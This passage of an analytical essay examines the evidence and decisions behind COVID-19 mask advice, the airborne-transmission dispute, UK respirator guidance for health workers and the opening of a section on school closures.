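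The rest of Greenhalgh's evidence came from individual cases and national infection trends. After one choir rehearsal, 45 of 60 singers fell ill. A man who wore a mask on a flight from China to Toronto and tested positive after landing infected nobody on board. The Czech Republic and Austria introduced distancing on the same day, but only the Czechs made face coverings compulsory immediately, and their new infections fell faster. Greenhalgh noted that changes in Austrian testing could explain this. She also observed that infections had fallen in every country that adopted masks as national policy, but most of those countries had adopted other measures too. This evidence makes a benefit plausible but gives little idea of its size.

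Greenhalgh pointed out that a 10 per cent cut in transmission can halve the number of cases after repeated rounds of infection. The arithmetic is right, since after seven rounds the number of new cases would be 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, of what it would otherwise have been. A short trial would capture only the initial 10 per cent cut, which would probably not be statistically significant. The compounding effect is the best support for the second premise, because it means that even a poor mask could be worth wearing.

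#### Whether masks cost little

Martin and colleagues listed discomfort, dehydration, skin complaints, headaches and exhaustion as possible harms. Greenhalgh replied that these findings came from health workers wearing medical-grade masks for long periods, and that nobody had shown such harms from home-made coverings. But when arguing for the benefits of masks, she had said that an absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and the same applies to harms that nobody has studied. Her appeal to common sense is more convincing, because cloth that people can wear all day as a T-shirt is unlikely to make them ill when worn as a mask.

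Some drawbacks of masks were never in doubt. The WHO said masks could cause difficulties for deaf people who rely on lip-reading, people with dementia or asthma, young children, and anyone living in a hot and humid climate. The burden was slight for most wearers but could be considerable for these groups, a difference that an average across all wearers hides.

Critics also doubted that the public could use masks properly, because even health workers struggle to put them on and take them off safely. Greenhalgh replied that the virus on a nurse's mask probably came from a patient and may infect the nurse, but any virus on a shopper's mask probably came from the shopper, and a normal hot wash is enough to clean the mask.

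Some feared that masks would create a false sense of security, leading people to wash their hands less and stand closer together, an effect known as risk compensation. Martin and colleagues supported this concern with a twenty-year-old review of injury prevention whose findings were mixed. Greenhalgh cited a newer review that found such behaviour rare. Teenagers vaccinated against the human papilloma virus did not appear to take more sexual risks, although some men taking drugs to prevent HIV may have done so. In two surveys from Hong Kong, people who wore masks also reported more handwashing and distancing, but this may only show that cautious people tend to take several precautions. This evidence did not rule out risk compensation, but the WHO had treated it as a reason against masks since January without better evidence that it occurred.

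Better evidence came later from the Bangladesh trial. Observers watched people in public and found 29 per cent keeping their distance in the villages with mask promotion, compared with 24 per cent in the others. The presence of staff urging people to wear masks may also have encouraged distancing, but the warnings had predicted that masks would reduce it.

Martin and colleagues also worried that employers and governments might take more risks, treating masks as permission for crowded offices and trains. Greenhalgh dismissed this as speculation and replied that prolonged lockdown also did dire harm. The concern deserved more attention, because she herself hoped that masks would help end lockdowns sooner. If a government reopens shops because customers wear masks, part of the benefit comes as extra freedom instead of fewer infections. That may be worthwhile, but it makes the effect of masks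 on infections hard to see in national figures.

Greenhalgh and colleagues argued that a shortage was a reason to make more masks and use cloth ones in the meantime. The third premise therefore holds reasonably well for cloth coverings, but less well for surgical masks in the spring of 2020, when public use left fewer for hospitals.

### What the later trials could detect

Three randomised trials tested masks in the community during or after the emergency. Henning Bundgaard and colleagues ran DANMASK-19 in Denmark, Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran one in Bangladesh, and researchers at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health ran the third.

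| Trial | Place, period and size | What researchers compared | Main result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANMASK-19 (published 2020) | Denmark, April to June 2020; 6,024 adults | Free surgical masks and advice to wear them outside the home, or no such advice | Infected: 1.8% with the advice, 2.1% without; odds ratio 0.82 | 0.54 to 1.23 |
| Bangladesh (published 2022) | November 2020 to April 2021; 600 villages, about 342,000 adults | Free masks and active promotion, or neither | Symptoms plus antibodies: 0.68% with promotion, 0.76% without; ratio 0.91 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
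| Norway (published 2024) | February to April 2023; 4,647 adults | A request to wear a surgical mask in public for 14 days, or a request not to | Self-reported respiratory infection: 8.9% with masks, 12.2% without; odds ratio 0.71 | 0.58 to 0.87 |

DANMASK-19 measured only protection of the wearer, at a time when few other Danes wore masks. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of infections and did not find one. Fewer than half of those in the mask group reported wearing the mask as instructed. Antibody tests detected most of the infections. Because only 2 per cent of participants were recorded as infected, a test that gave a false positive for one uninfected person in 200 would have produced about a quarter of all recorded cases. These false positives would have occurred equally in both groups, making the groups look more alike.

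The Bangladesh trial came closest to answering Greenhalgh's question, because it compared whole villages and so captured protection of others as well as of wearers. Mask wearing was 13 per cent in the comparison villages and 42 per cent in the villages where masks were promoted, which had about 9 per cent fewer symptomatic infections. If the effect grows in proportion to wearing, going from no one wearing masks to everyone wearing them would prevent about a third of such infections, but no one has tested that. In villages that received surgical masks, the reduction was 11 per cent overall and 35 per cent among people over 60. For cloth masks, which the CDC and the WHO had recommended to most people, the result was too imprecise to show a benefit.

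The result is also fragile. The researchers asked only people who reported symptoms for blood samples, so they missed infections without symptoms, and many of those asked declined. They counted 1,086 confirmed cases in the mask villages and 1,106 in the others, a difference of 20. Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht reanalysed the data and pointed out that the mask villages had more participants, about 178,000 compared with 164,000, which accounts for most of the difference in rates. Staff knew which villages had been assigned masks when they enrolled households, and Chikina and colleagues suspected that this had affected whom they enrolled. If the extra participants were healthier than average, part of the apparent benefit came from enrolment rather than from masks.

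The Norwegian trial had the clearest statistical result but the least objective outcome. Wearing a mask for two weeks prevented about one self-reported infection for every 31 people. But participants knew which group they were in, and those who believed in masks may have been less likely to report a sore throat as an infection. There were too few cases of COVID-19 to show whether masks prevented it, and the odds ratio for self-reported COVID-19 was 1.07, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.98. The trial also took place in 2023, when most people had some immunity to the virus, and it measured only protection of the wearer.

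### The Cochrane review and its correction

In January 2023 Cochrane published an update of its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses, led by Tom Jefferson. It included DANMASK-19 and the Bangladesh trial but appeared before the Norwegian one. The reviewers considered only randomised trials, most of them about influenza and other earlier infections. They estimated that the risk of illness resembling influenza or COVID-19 with masks was 0.95 times the risk without (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09). For laboratory-confirmed infections, the ratio was 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42). They concluded that masks in the community "probably" made little or no difference, but warned that their confidence in the estimates was limited.

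Jefferson was less guarded in an interview, saying of masks that there was "just no evidence that they make any difference", according to Science-Based Medicine, a blog critical of the review. Opponents of mask rules cited the review as proof that masks don't work, and it was cited against the CDC's director before a congressional committee. In March Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, called that reading "inaccurate and misleading". She said the reviewers had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the trials were too limited to show whether wearing one lowers a person's risk. She apologised for the wording of the summary, promised to revise it, and said Jefferson's remark misrepresented the findings.

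Soares-Weiser was right about the remark. An interval from 0.72 to 1.42 is compatible with a useful benefit, and a set of trials that includes the one in Bangladesh is not "no evidence". But the review's own wording contributed to the public misreading. The reviewers had written that masks probably made little difference and had graded their certainty on that point as moderate, which in GRADE means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate. Soares-Weiser's distinction between promoting masks and wearing them is correct and important, but a reader of the original summary would have had trouble finding it.

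The choice of evidence mattered as much as the wording. In a comment reproduced by Science-Based Medicine, Tufekci says that the last version of the review before the pandemic, also led by Jefferson, considered other kinds of study and found masks and respirators the most consistently supported of the physical measures. Observational studies from the pandemic also supported masks. When a hospital group in Massachusetts made masks universal, the infection rate among its staff stopped rising at 21 per cent and fell to 11 per cent. Researchers compared German regions that introduced mask rules at different times and estimated that masks cut the daily growth of reported infections by about 47 per cent. Both effects are far larger than any found in the trials. However, the hospital group's change coincided with wider restrictions on public life, and the German estimate may partly reflect other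 local changes.

Jefferson thought that governments should have settled the matter by randomising half of Britain or Italy to masks at the start. Science-Based Medicine objected that this would have been impractical, and also unethical because researchers may withhold a measure only if they are unsure whether it helps. The practical objection is strong, but the ethical one is weaker because competent researchers disagreed about whether masks helped. Tufekci had suggested handing out masks in some towns first while there were too few for everyone. Most people in the other towns would have gone without masks anyway.

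### Combining trials with mechanisms

A year after the Cochrane update, a narrative review led by Greenhalgh added mechanistic evidence to the trials and judged the evidence for masks strong and consistent. The two conclusions can hardly both be right, and they differ largely because the teams admitted different kinds of evidence. Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol*, propose a method for deciding such cases. They start from Evidential Pluralism, the philosophical position that establishing a cause generally requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism that could produce it.

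They separate the question of whether masks block infectious particles, which is mainly for physics and engineering, from the question of whether mask rules get people to wear masks, which is for the social sciences. For each question, they plan to select strong and influential studies of every kind, including trials, then use Bayesian methods to calculate how confident one should be that masks work and how large the effect is. Mechanistic evidence could also explain a disappointing trial, for instance by showing that the masks fitted badly. They intend to compare the results with the Cochrane review, Greenhalgh's own review and a fourth approach based on theories of how policies work.

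The plan addresses a gap in GRADE, which has no good way to combine a filtration test with a village trial. It also leaves much to judgement. Greenhalgh and colleagues will select studies for what they can contribute instead of including every eligible study, and will start with the collection from Greenhalgh's earlier review. Two reviewers will choose independently, and the outside advisers include specialists in conventional reviews. Sceptics will still want to know whether a team without a prior position would pick the same studies and give mechanisms the same weight. The protocol, published in November 2025, contains no findings, so it provides no evidence yet on whether masks work.

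### Whether masks worked, and whether the advice was right

The evidence supports a modest benefit from masks. Masks stop some of the particles that carry the virus, and the trials are compatible with a reduction in infections of roughly a tenth when some of a population starts to wear them. The trials are evidence against surgical masks giving very strong protection to wearers when the people around them are unmasked. No trial has measured what happens when nearly everyone wears a good mask, and the direct evidence is weakest for cloth masks.

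Whether it was right to recommend masks in April 2020 depends on what people knew then, not on what later trials found. The pooled influenza trials suggested a benefit but did not establish one. Researchers had good evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Cloth coverings were cheap and easy to stop using, and they did not deplete hospital supplies. Where infections were rising, it was therefore reasonable to recommend them for crowded indoor places, even if a useful effect was far from certain.

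Greenhalgh and colleagues claimed more than this when they wrote that masks could have a "substantial impact" on transmission. They called for urgent tests of whether people could learn to wear masks properly and whether industry could make enough of them, but not for tests of whether masks reduced infections, which was the point in dispute. They argued for encouraging people to wear masks, not compelling them. Their premise that masks had few drawbacks did not cover the enforcement, fines and resentment that a legal requirement brings.

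## Airborne transmission and protection for health workers

How much a mask helps depends on how the virus travels. Early in 2020, most health agencies assumed it spread through droplets, and in hospitals that assumption largely determined whether a nurse beside a coughing patient wore a respirator or a surgical mask.

### Droplets unless shown to be airborne

Infection control specialists divided the particles people breathe out by size, with the boundary at a diameter of 5 micrometres (0.005 millimetres). They expected larger particles, called droplets, to land within a metre or two, and smaller ones to float. They called a disease airborne only if there was strong evidence that it spread through floating particles. Few diseases met this standard. *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (Lewis, 2022) gives measles, chickenpox and tuberculosis as examples. Specialists treated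 most other respiratory infections as droplet diseases.

Each label triggered its own precautions:

| Label | What staff wear | Where the patient stays |
|---|---|---|
| Droplet | Surgical mask, with eye protection at close range | Ordinary room or ward, with space between beds |
| Airborne | Respirator | Single room, with air extracted so that it does not leak into the corridor |

British guidance also required FFP3 respirators for "aerosol-generating procedures", such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe, even when the disease was classified as droplet-spread. Planners had practical reasons to use the airborne label sparingly, because hospitals have few suitable rooms and every respirator wearer has to pass a fit test.

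The 5-micrometre boundary conflicts with the physics. In still air a small particle soon falls at a steady speed,

v = ρgd² ÷ 18μ

where ρ is the density of the particle (roughly that of water), g the acceleration due to gravity, d the diameter and μ the viscosity of air. For a particle released 1.5 metres above the floor, about the height of an adult's mouth, this gives:

| Diameter | Time to reach the floor | Distance drifted in a draught of 10 cm per second |
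|---|---|---|
| 5 micrometres | 33 minutes | 200 metres |
| 20 micrometres | 2 minutes | 12 metres |
| 50 micrometres | 20 seconds | 2 metres |
| 100 micrometres | 5 seconds | 50 centimetres |

Under the old rule, a particle of 20 micrometres counted as a droplet, yet it can cross most rooms before it lands. Particles also dry out in the air, and one that shrinks to a third of its diameter falls nine times more slowly. In *An expert report on the physical sciences underpinning Covid-19 transmission*, written for the UK's public Covid inquiry, Beggs (2024) places the boundary between droplets and floating particles at about 100 micrometres, as physicists and engineers do. The calculation removes size as a reason for assuming that most particles fall, but it does not show that floating particles carry enough live virus to infect anyone.

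The figure of 5 micrometres probably came from research on tuberculosis. The bacterium has to reach the deepest part of the lungs to cause infection, and only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres get that far. Later writers seem to have mistaken this limit for the size at which particles begin to float. The preference for explaining infection by droplets is older. The aerosol scientist Jose-Luis Jimenez, who led a historical analysis summarised by Medical Xpress (2022), traces it to the rise of germ theory and the rejection of "miasma", the belief that bad air causes disease. Doctors who had fought that belief were wary of any claim that infection travelled through the air. Droplet transmission was therefore the default assumption long before anyone graded the evidence for it.

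### From "FACT" to "airborne"

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted on social media, under the heading "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. Eleven days earlier, American researchers had reported that the virus stayed infectious for three hours in the air inside a rotating drum. The WHO objected that the aerosol was made by a machine and did not resemble a human cough. This was a fair criticism of the experiment, but it left the question open and did not justify saying that COVID-19 was not airborne.

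In early April the physicist Lidia Morawska arranged a video call between the WHO and a group of scientists who studied airborne particles. The scientists described outbreaks that had occurred despite distancing and handwashing, and argued that infectious air was the most likely cause. The WHO's experts wanted more direct proof that the air contained a lot of virus. In *Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Airborne Transmission* (2023), Morawska and other members of the group recall that the WHO dismissed their concerns.

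The best-known of these outbreaks began on 10 March at the choir rehearsal in Skagit County, Washington, that Greenhalgh had cited in her case for masks. One singer had mild symptoms. Early press reports gave 45 cases, but local health officials later counted 53 among the 61 people present, and two people died. The officials thought droplets and shared surfaces could have been responsible, because the singers had sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs. Shelly Miller, Jimenez and colleagues reconstructed the evening and found this unlikely, because one person would have had to come close to almost everyone or touch the same objects as they did.

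Miller and colleagues then used a standard model in which everyone breathes the same well-mixed air. If each person inhales n infectious doses on average, the share who become infected is 1 − e^(−n). If all 52 of the other cases caught the virus at the rehearsal, that share was 87 per cent, and n was about 2. They calculated how much virus the singer must have exhaled to deliver this dose, and considered the amount high but possible. Because the model assumes airborne transmission, a good fit cannot prove it. The seating and movement of the singers are strong but circumstantial evidence against droplet transmission.

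In July, with the support of 239 scientists, Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal to health authorities. They cited the precautionary principle and asked for better ventilation and less crowding. Three days later the WHO accepted in a scientific brief that airborne transmission "cannot be ruled out" in poorly ventilated spaces, but added that droplets and contaminated surfaces could also explain the clusters. The CDC went further in October, describing circumstances in which airborne transmission appeared to have occurred, such as long exposure to singing or shouting in enclosed rooms.

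The WHO's public information changed more slowly. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that until May 2021 the agency's web page on transmission still described droplets between people in close contact as the main route. The WHO did not use the word "airborne" there until December 2021. According to Lewis, this was the agency's clearest statement up to then, and interviews with dozens of specialists suggested that mistaken assumptions about respiratory viruses had delayed it.

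In April 2024 an expert group convened by the WHO proposed new terminology, including the general phrase "pathogens that transmit through the air". The phrase covers both inhalation and "direct deposition", in which particles land on the eyes, nose or mouth. The group did not assign any diseases to these routes and asked for more research. Beggs welcomes the attempt but thinks the general phrase hides physical differences that matter for protection.

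Nearly 21 months passed between the WHO's denial that the virus was airborne and its own use of the word. Its practical advice came sooner. The agency discussed poorly ventilated spaces in July 2020, and its mask advice that December depended on ventilation. But people who had read that the virus was not airborne had little reason to open a window, and the WHO did not withdraw that message as prominently as it had issued it.

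### What counted as proof

Sceptics wanted researchers to grow live virus from the air around patients. Tests had often found the virus's genetic material in hospital air, but such material can come from dead virus. In a WHO-funded review published in March 2021, Carl Heneghan, Tom Jefferson and colleagues wrote that the lack of live virus in the samples ruled out firm conclusions about airborne transmission.

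This test is reasonable but often fails, because infectious particles are sparse in a large room and the equipment that collects them can destroy the virus. In the *Lancet* the following month, Greenhalgh, Jimenez and colleagues pointed out that nobody had ever grown measles virus or the tuberculosis bacterium from room air, although both diseases are accepted as airborne. A negative culture is therefore weak evidence against the airborne route. By October 2020, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control had also noted two studies in which researchers grew SARS-CoV-2, at low concentrations, from the air of a hospital room.

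Droplet transmission never had to pass the same test. The main evidence for it was that people close to a patient catch the disease more often than people farther away. But the air nearest an infected person also contains the most aerosol, just as smoke is thickest near a smoker, so both routes predict this pattern. Nobody had shown by culture that droplets landing on the face caused most infections. In its July brief, the WHO gave weight to the fact that droplets could explain an outbreak, but did not accept the airborne route's ability to explain the same outbreak as proof.

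Defenders of the droplet view had better arguments than the failed cultures. In the spring of 2020, each infected person infected two or three others on average, compared with a dozen or more for measles. In one Singapore hospital, 41 health workers, most of them wearing surgical masks, had close contact with a patient during procedures such as intubation, and none caught the virus. These observations were evidence that the virus spread less easily than measles, but they did not exclude airborne transmission. Contagiousness also depends on how much virus people exhale and when, and tuberculosis is airborne but not very contagious.

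The rule about aerosol-generating procedures also rested on weak evidence, largely studies of the 2003 SARS outbreak, which reviewers in 2012 had graded as very low certainty under GRADE. Later measurements further weakened the case for the rule. In research cited in an exhibit published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), coughing produced about as much fine aerosol as loud speech or singing. A patient coughing on an ordinary ward could therefore be a source of aerosol without undergoing any procedure.

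Agencies applied a stricter evidence standard to the airborne route than to the one they already believed in. By the summer of 2020, the evidence supported treating both routes as plausible, with their relative shares unknown. Confidence in the airborne route has grown since then. Beggs considers inhalation the dominant route and reports that the WHO now considers this likely, but that many infection control professionals still disagreed in August 2024.

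### The meeting of 22 December 2020

In Britain the dispute was about protective equipment. In March 2020 the government stopped classifying COVID-19 as a "high consequence infectious disease", a category with stricter protection for staff. The COVID-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance (CATA), which campaigned for health workers, links this decision to an inappropriate downgrading of their protection. From April the Infection Prevention and Control Cell (IPC Cell), whose members came from the health service and public health agencies, drafted hospital guidance for all four UK nations. For most of the pandemic, staff outside intensive care were to wear surgical masks except during the listed procedures.

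Barry Jones, who chaired CATA, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that modellers had advised SAGE as early as 14 April 2020 that the virus was likely to spread by aerosol, and that the cell ignored this advice. SAGE's position was less definite than his account implies. Members of the cell later quoted SAGE as saying that the evidence for aerosol spread was not strong enough to recommend respirators outside high-risk clinical areas.

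The question became urgent in December, when the more transmissible Alpha variant was spreading in south-east England. The cell met on 22 December to discuss a rapid review of the variant and a modelling paper on infections in hospitals. The minutes, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), record the advice of Colin Brown of Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency: "Our understanding of aerosol transmission has changed." He recommended moving to FFP3 respirators as a precaution while the cell waited for evidence, with a review after a week.

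Other members refused for several reasons. Laura Imrie, from Scotland's infection control service, wanted to look for the evidence first. Lisa Ritchie, who chaired the meeting, thought it wrong to change equipment when hospitals were not reliably following existing precautions and nothing showed that the variant spread by a different route. Others worried about respirator stocks and staff who would have to stop work if they failed a fit test. Eleri Davies of Public Health Wales, however, supported precaution in high-risk areas because staff were losing confidence. The group concluded that the available evidence did not justify a change.

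That conclusion depended on how the cell had framed its question. The rapid review examined whether Alpha spread differently from earlier variants and found no sign that it did. But Brown argued that scientists now understood the transmission of every variant differently. If the old guidance had underestimated aerosol transmission from the start, finding that Alpha spread in the same way as earlier variants did not justify keeping that guidance.

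PHE set out its case the next day in *The use of FFP3 respirators for all suspected and confirmed COVID-19 patients* (2020). Early tests suggested that people infected with Alpha carried about three times as much virus. One hospital had reported 65 staff off sick with COVID-19 in November and 170 in December. PHE also reported that a quick analysis by NHS England had found no more staff sickness than expected from local infection rates. PHE still judged it "prudent to adopt a pre-cautionary approach in the absence of evidence".

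Under the limited proposal, staff would wear FFP3 respirators when caring for suspected or confirmed patients wherever managers could not immediately improve ventilation or other controls. PHE would review the evidence weekly and reconsider the advice if staff were found to face no extra risk. Vaccination would also soon reduce the danger. In community care, where fit testing was harder to arrange, staff could use lower-rated FFP2 respirators for the time being. These terms closely match the European Commission's conditions for a precautionary measure.

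The fullest case against came from Imrie (2020) in an email to colleagues, *UK IPC guidance consensus by 12md 23rd Dec 2020*. She argued that the evidence on the route of transmission had not changed, and that reports of outbreaks in choirs and restaurants included no air sampling. The lack of air sampling is a weak objection, because nobody had sampled those rooms for droplets either. Her practical points were stronger. Patients who caught the virus in hospital seemed to infect more people than those admitted with it, so giving respirators only to staff on COVID-19 wards would protect the wrong areas. That is at least as good an argument for issuing respirators more widely, which PHE favoured. She also argued that respirators for staff would do little about infections between patients, which the modelling paper had identified as the most common kind.

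When the IPC Cell (2020) met again that day, PHE alone recommended FFP3 respirators for all medium- and high-risk areas, and the cell kept its position. Scotland's representative expected serious difficulties in care homes. Northern Ireland's representative warned that a change without robust evidence might make staff think they had lacked proper protection until then. Another member said higher protection "would be difficult to go back on" once introduced. Someone asked why staff on COVID-19 wards did not have higher infection rates if the virus was in the air, although a colleague had reported the day before that those rates had risen.

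### From surgical masks to "all relevant staff"

Early in 2021 the health department defended the decision in an answer to Parliament, reproduced on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament. It repeated that a review had found no change in the mode of transmission, and left hospitals to decide on respirators through their own risk assessments. In February PHE began convening a panel to assess the evidence on masks and aerosol. Hospitals could already exceed the national guidance, and some had done so by December 2020. At Addenbrooke's in Cambridge, researchers compared staff infections before and after the hospital introduced FFP3 respirators on its COVID-19 wards. They estimated that the change prevented at least half of the infections that staff would otherwise have caught there. The study covered a single hospital with few cases, and other conditions changed over the same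 winter, but its result came from the kind of ward where respirator use was in dispute.

National guidance changed in January 2022, after the Omicron variant had arrived. According to a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry by Susan Hopkins, chief medical adviser at the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which had replaced PHE, officials agreed on 7 January that the guidance already allowed enough use of respirators but that its wording could be more "enabling". They also noted that fit testing would make wide use difficult even if later evidence favoured it. The revised guidance of 17 January said that respirators should be available to all relevant staff where a risk assessment called for them.

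The cell also deleted the word "wholly" from the guidance. The old text had required respirators for infections spread "wholly" by the airborne route, which excluded any disease that also spread by droplets. After the change, many readers concluded that they should wear respirators for every COVID-19 patient. Hopkins says this caused significant confusion, partly because the guidance no longer explained how the virus spread.

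UKHSA had meanwhile planned a trial that would randomly assign hospitals to use either surgical masks, except during aerosol-generating procedures, or FFP3 respirators for all contact with patients. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funding body, rejected the application on 31 January 2022 but offered to consider a revised one. Almost two years into the pandemic, officials were still citing the lack of good evidence on respirators, and the trial that might have provided such evidence had not begun.

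### How weak the respirator evidence was

Hopkins testified in person in September 2024. According to BBC News' *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told*, she accepted that FFP3 respirators protect very well in laboratory tests but called the evidence that they outperformed surgical masks on wards "weak". She said strong evidence of protection would have led to a recommendation. She also described harms among staff who wore respirators for long periods, including facial ulcers, breathing difficulties and dehydration.

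Her account describes a demand for proof that respirators performed better in real use. PHE had not insisted on such proof in December 2020, when it recommended respirators despite the uncertainty. When asked about this, Hopkins said the disagreement showed that PHE had avoided groupthink. That may be true of PHE, but it does not explain why a temporary measure to protect staff during a surge needed strong evidence.

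The main trial on this question appeared in November 2022, ten months after the British guidance changed. Mark Loeb and colleagues randomly assigned 1,009 health workers in Canada, Israel, Pakistan and Egypt to wear either surgical masks or fit-tested N95 respirators when caring for patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19. Over ten weeks, 52 of 497 workers in the surgical mask group (10.5 per cent) had a confirmed infection, compared with 47 of 507 in the respirator group (9.3 per cent). The hazard ratio, which compares infection rates over time, was 1.14 for surgical masks compared with respirators, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.69.

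Loeb and colleagues designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether one option is worse than another by more than a chosen margin. They would accept surgical masks as not inferior to respirators if they could rule out a doubling of the infection rate. Masks met that standard, but the margin was generous. The confidence interval allows for respirators cutting infections by up to 41 per cent or raising them by up to 30 per cent compared with masks, so the trial did not settle which protects health workers better.

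Several features of the trial would also have made the two groups look more alike. Participants could catch the virus at home or from colleagues, when their assigned mask gave no protection. If half the infections happened outside patient care, a respirator that prevented 40 per cent of those caught from patients would reduce the total by only 20 per cent. Workers in the surgical mask group could also use a respirator when they judged the risk high. About three-quarters of the infections occurred in Egypt, largely during the Omicron wave, and the two groups there did about equally well. In Canada there were eight infections with surgical masks and three with respirators, too few to show whether respirators protected better.

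The trial is evidence that switching to respirators for patient care did not bring a very large reduction in infections overall, but it does not show that the two kinds of mask protect equally well against a patient's breath. It also could not have informed the decision of December 2020, when the cell had laboratory evidence that respirators filter far better and fit more closely, and influenza trials that had found no clear advantage for them.

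### The inquiry's recommendation

Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published its *Module 3 Report*, on healthcare, on 19 March 2026. She found that "fundamental flaws" in the guidance on preventing infection had put patients and health workers at risk. According to the *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the initial guidance was based on the assumption that the virus spread by contact and did not take proper account of airborne transmission. Saunders Law, which represented health workers' groups, highlights her finding that the authorities took "insufficient steps" to adapt the guidance as knowledge grew.

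Hallett recommended that the government have a successor to the IPC Cell ready for the next pandemic, with clear lines of responsibility and members who include experts in how viruses spread. The new body would have to give reasons for its precautions. According to *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations*, it must also account for all plausible routes of transmission "until sufficient evidence emerges to rule out specific routes". She also asked for more fit testers, which addresses one of the cell's strongest practical objections.

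Hallett's rule would reverse the burden of proof for routes of transmission, so anyone who doubted the airborne route would have to exclude it. The rule's effect would depend heavily on how "plausible" was interpreted, since it is very hard to prove that a virus never spreads in a particular way. The rule also leaves the choice of equipment open. A body can account for airborne transmission through ventilation, air filters or respirators, and PHE had proposed FFP3 only where hospitals could not quickly make other improvements. Under the rule, the cell could not have relied on the variant's unchanged mode of transmission in December 2020, but it would still have had to weigh the benefits of respirators against shortages, discomfort and staff absences.

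CATA objected to this gap. In *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn*, a statement issued through the British Occupational Hygiene Society, it welcomed the finding that officials had ignored expert evidence but condemned the report's call for more research on respirators. It noted that the health service already uses FFP3 for other airborne infections, and that nobody had shown the inquiry that surgical masks protect equally well. Hopkins wanted proof that respirators were better and CATA wanted proof that surgical masks were as good, but Loeb's confidence interval is too wide to establish either.

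CATA also complained that the report held nobody to account. In June, the Greater Manchester Hazards Centre (2026), which campaigns on workplace safety, called for enforceable law instead of more recommendations, and for compulsory reviews of guidance when new evidence emerges.

On the day of publication, the government promised to learn the inquiry's lessons. Six days later it published a pandemic strategy, backed by about £1 billion, with plans to restock protective equipment in a variety of products and sizes. CATA criticised the strategy for treating respirators as a last resort, arguing that they are the only option for staff working close to an infectious patient. This overstates the case, because ventilation also lowers the dose a nurse inhales, though it helps least at the bedside. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3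 report* (2026) followed on 14 September.

### The earlier lesson from Ontario

Archie Campbell, a Canadian judge, had reached a similar conclusion in the final report of Ontario's SARS Commission, completed in December 2006. SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, killed 44 people in Ontario in 2003, including two nurses and a doctor, and the province appointed Campbell to investigate. Experts had disagreed over whether SARS was airborne and whether staff needed N95 respirators, and many hospital workers had gone without respirators that fitted them. Campbell declined to settle the scientific dispute. "The point is not science, but safety," he wrote, and he recommended taking reasonable steps to reduce risk without waiting for scientific certainty.

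He contrasted Toronto with Vancouver, where hospital staff had started with a high level of protection and relaxed it as they learned more. Vancouver avoided a large outbreak, but comparing two cities cannot show how much respirators contributed, because chance and early detection also affected which hospital received an unrecognised case. Still, starting with strict precautions was workable in Vancouver, at least with few patients.

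Campbell's rule went further than Hallett's because he applied precaution to the respirator itself, so a hospital would provide one while experts still disagreed about the benefit. Hallett applied precaution to the route of transmission and left the comparison between masks to further research. Campbell's version gives staff clearer protection, but it is harder to follow when respirators are scarce, as they were in 2020, when health services around the world wanted them at once, while Toronto's hospitals had only had to equip staff for a few hundred cases.

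Campbell's recommendation did not bind later officials. In March 2020 Ontario moved from airborne to droplet precautions for routine care of COVID-19 patients, but kept respirators for aerosol-generating procedures.

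## School closures, where both choices could do serious harm

Closing a school protects people from infection but takes lessons, meals and company away from children. Most of the people it protects are adults, because COVID-19 was usually mild in children. The stakes are also higher than with masks, because months without school can set a child back for years, and an outbreak that starts in a classroom can kill a pupil's grandmother. Officials could call either closing schools or keeping them open the cautious choice, depending on which harm they feared more. This is an example of the general objection that precaution forbids every option.

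Most governments closed their schools. *The COVID-19 Schools Infection Survey in England* reports that 29 countries had closed schools nationally by 11 March 2020, and 107 had a week later. The total eventually reached 188, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Circulation in the School Setting*, and by March 2021 full or partial closures had disrupted schooling for an average of 25 weeks worldwide.

### What officials inferred from influenza

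Nobody had run a trial of school closures, so officials relied on experience with influenza. Children catch influenza easily and pass it to each other, while adults are often partly immune, so closing schools interrupts much of its spread. Influenza is also dangerous to children. A witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that closing a school with an influenza outbreak therefore protects its own pupils, but this reason appeared weaker for COVID-19 even in the first weeks.

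Viner, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *School closure and management practices during coronavirus outbreaks including COVID-19*, reviewed what researchers had learned about school closures from SARS, other coronaviruses and the first weeks of the pandemic. Russell Viner was then president of the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health. The team searched 616 articles and found 16 relevant studies. As Education Business' *School closures play only 'marginal' role in containing COVID-19* reports, data from SARS did not generally support closures, and one model predicted that closing UK schools alone would prevent only 2 to 4 per cent of COVID-19 deaths. Viner and colleagues warned that influenza was a poor guide, because closures do little against a virus that spreads fast and does not depend mainly on children. They also listed possible harms, including nurses staying at home to look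 after their children and grandparents catching the virus while babysitting.

Viner sent a draft to Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, between 15 and 17 March. On 17 March the modelling group that advised SAGE judged it almost certain that closures "will not make the epidemic worse". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) heard that the group estimated closures would cut the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, by 10 to 20 per cent. On 18 March SAGE advised that closures combined with other measures could help bring that number below one and would work best if they started early. The government announced the closure the same day.

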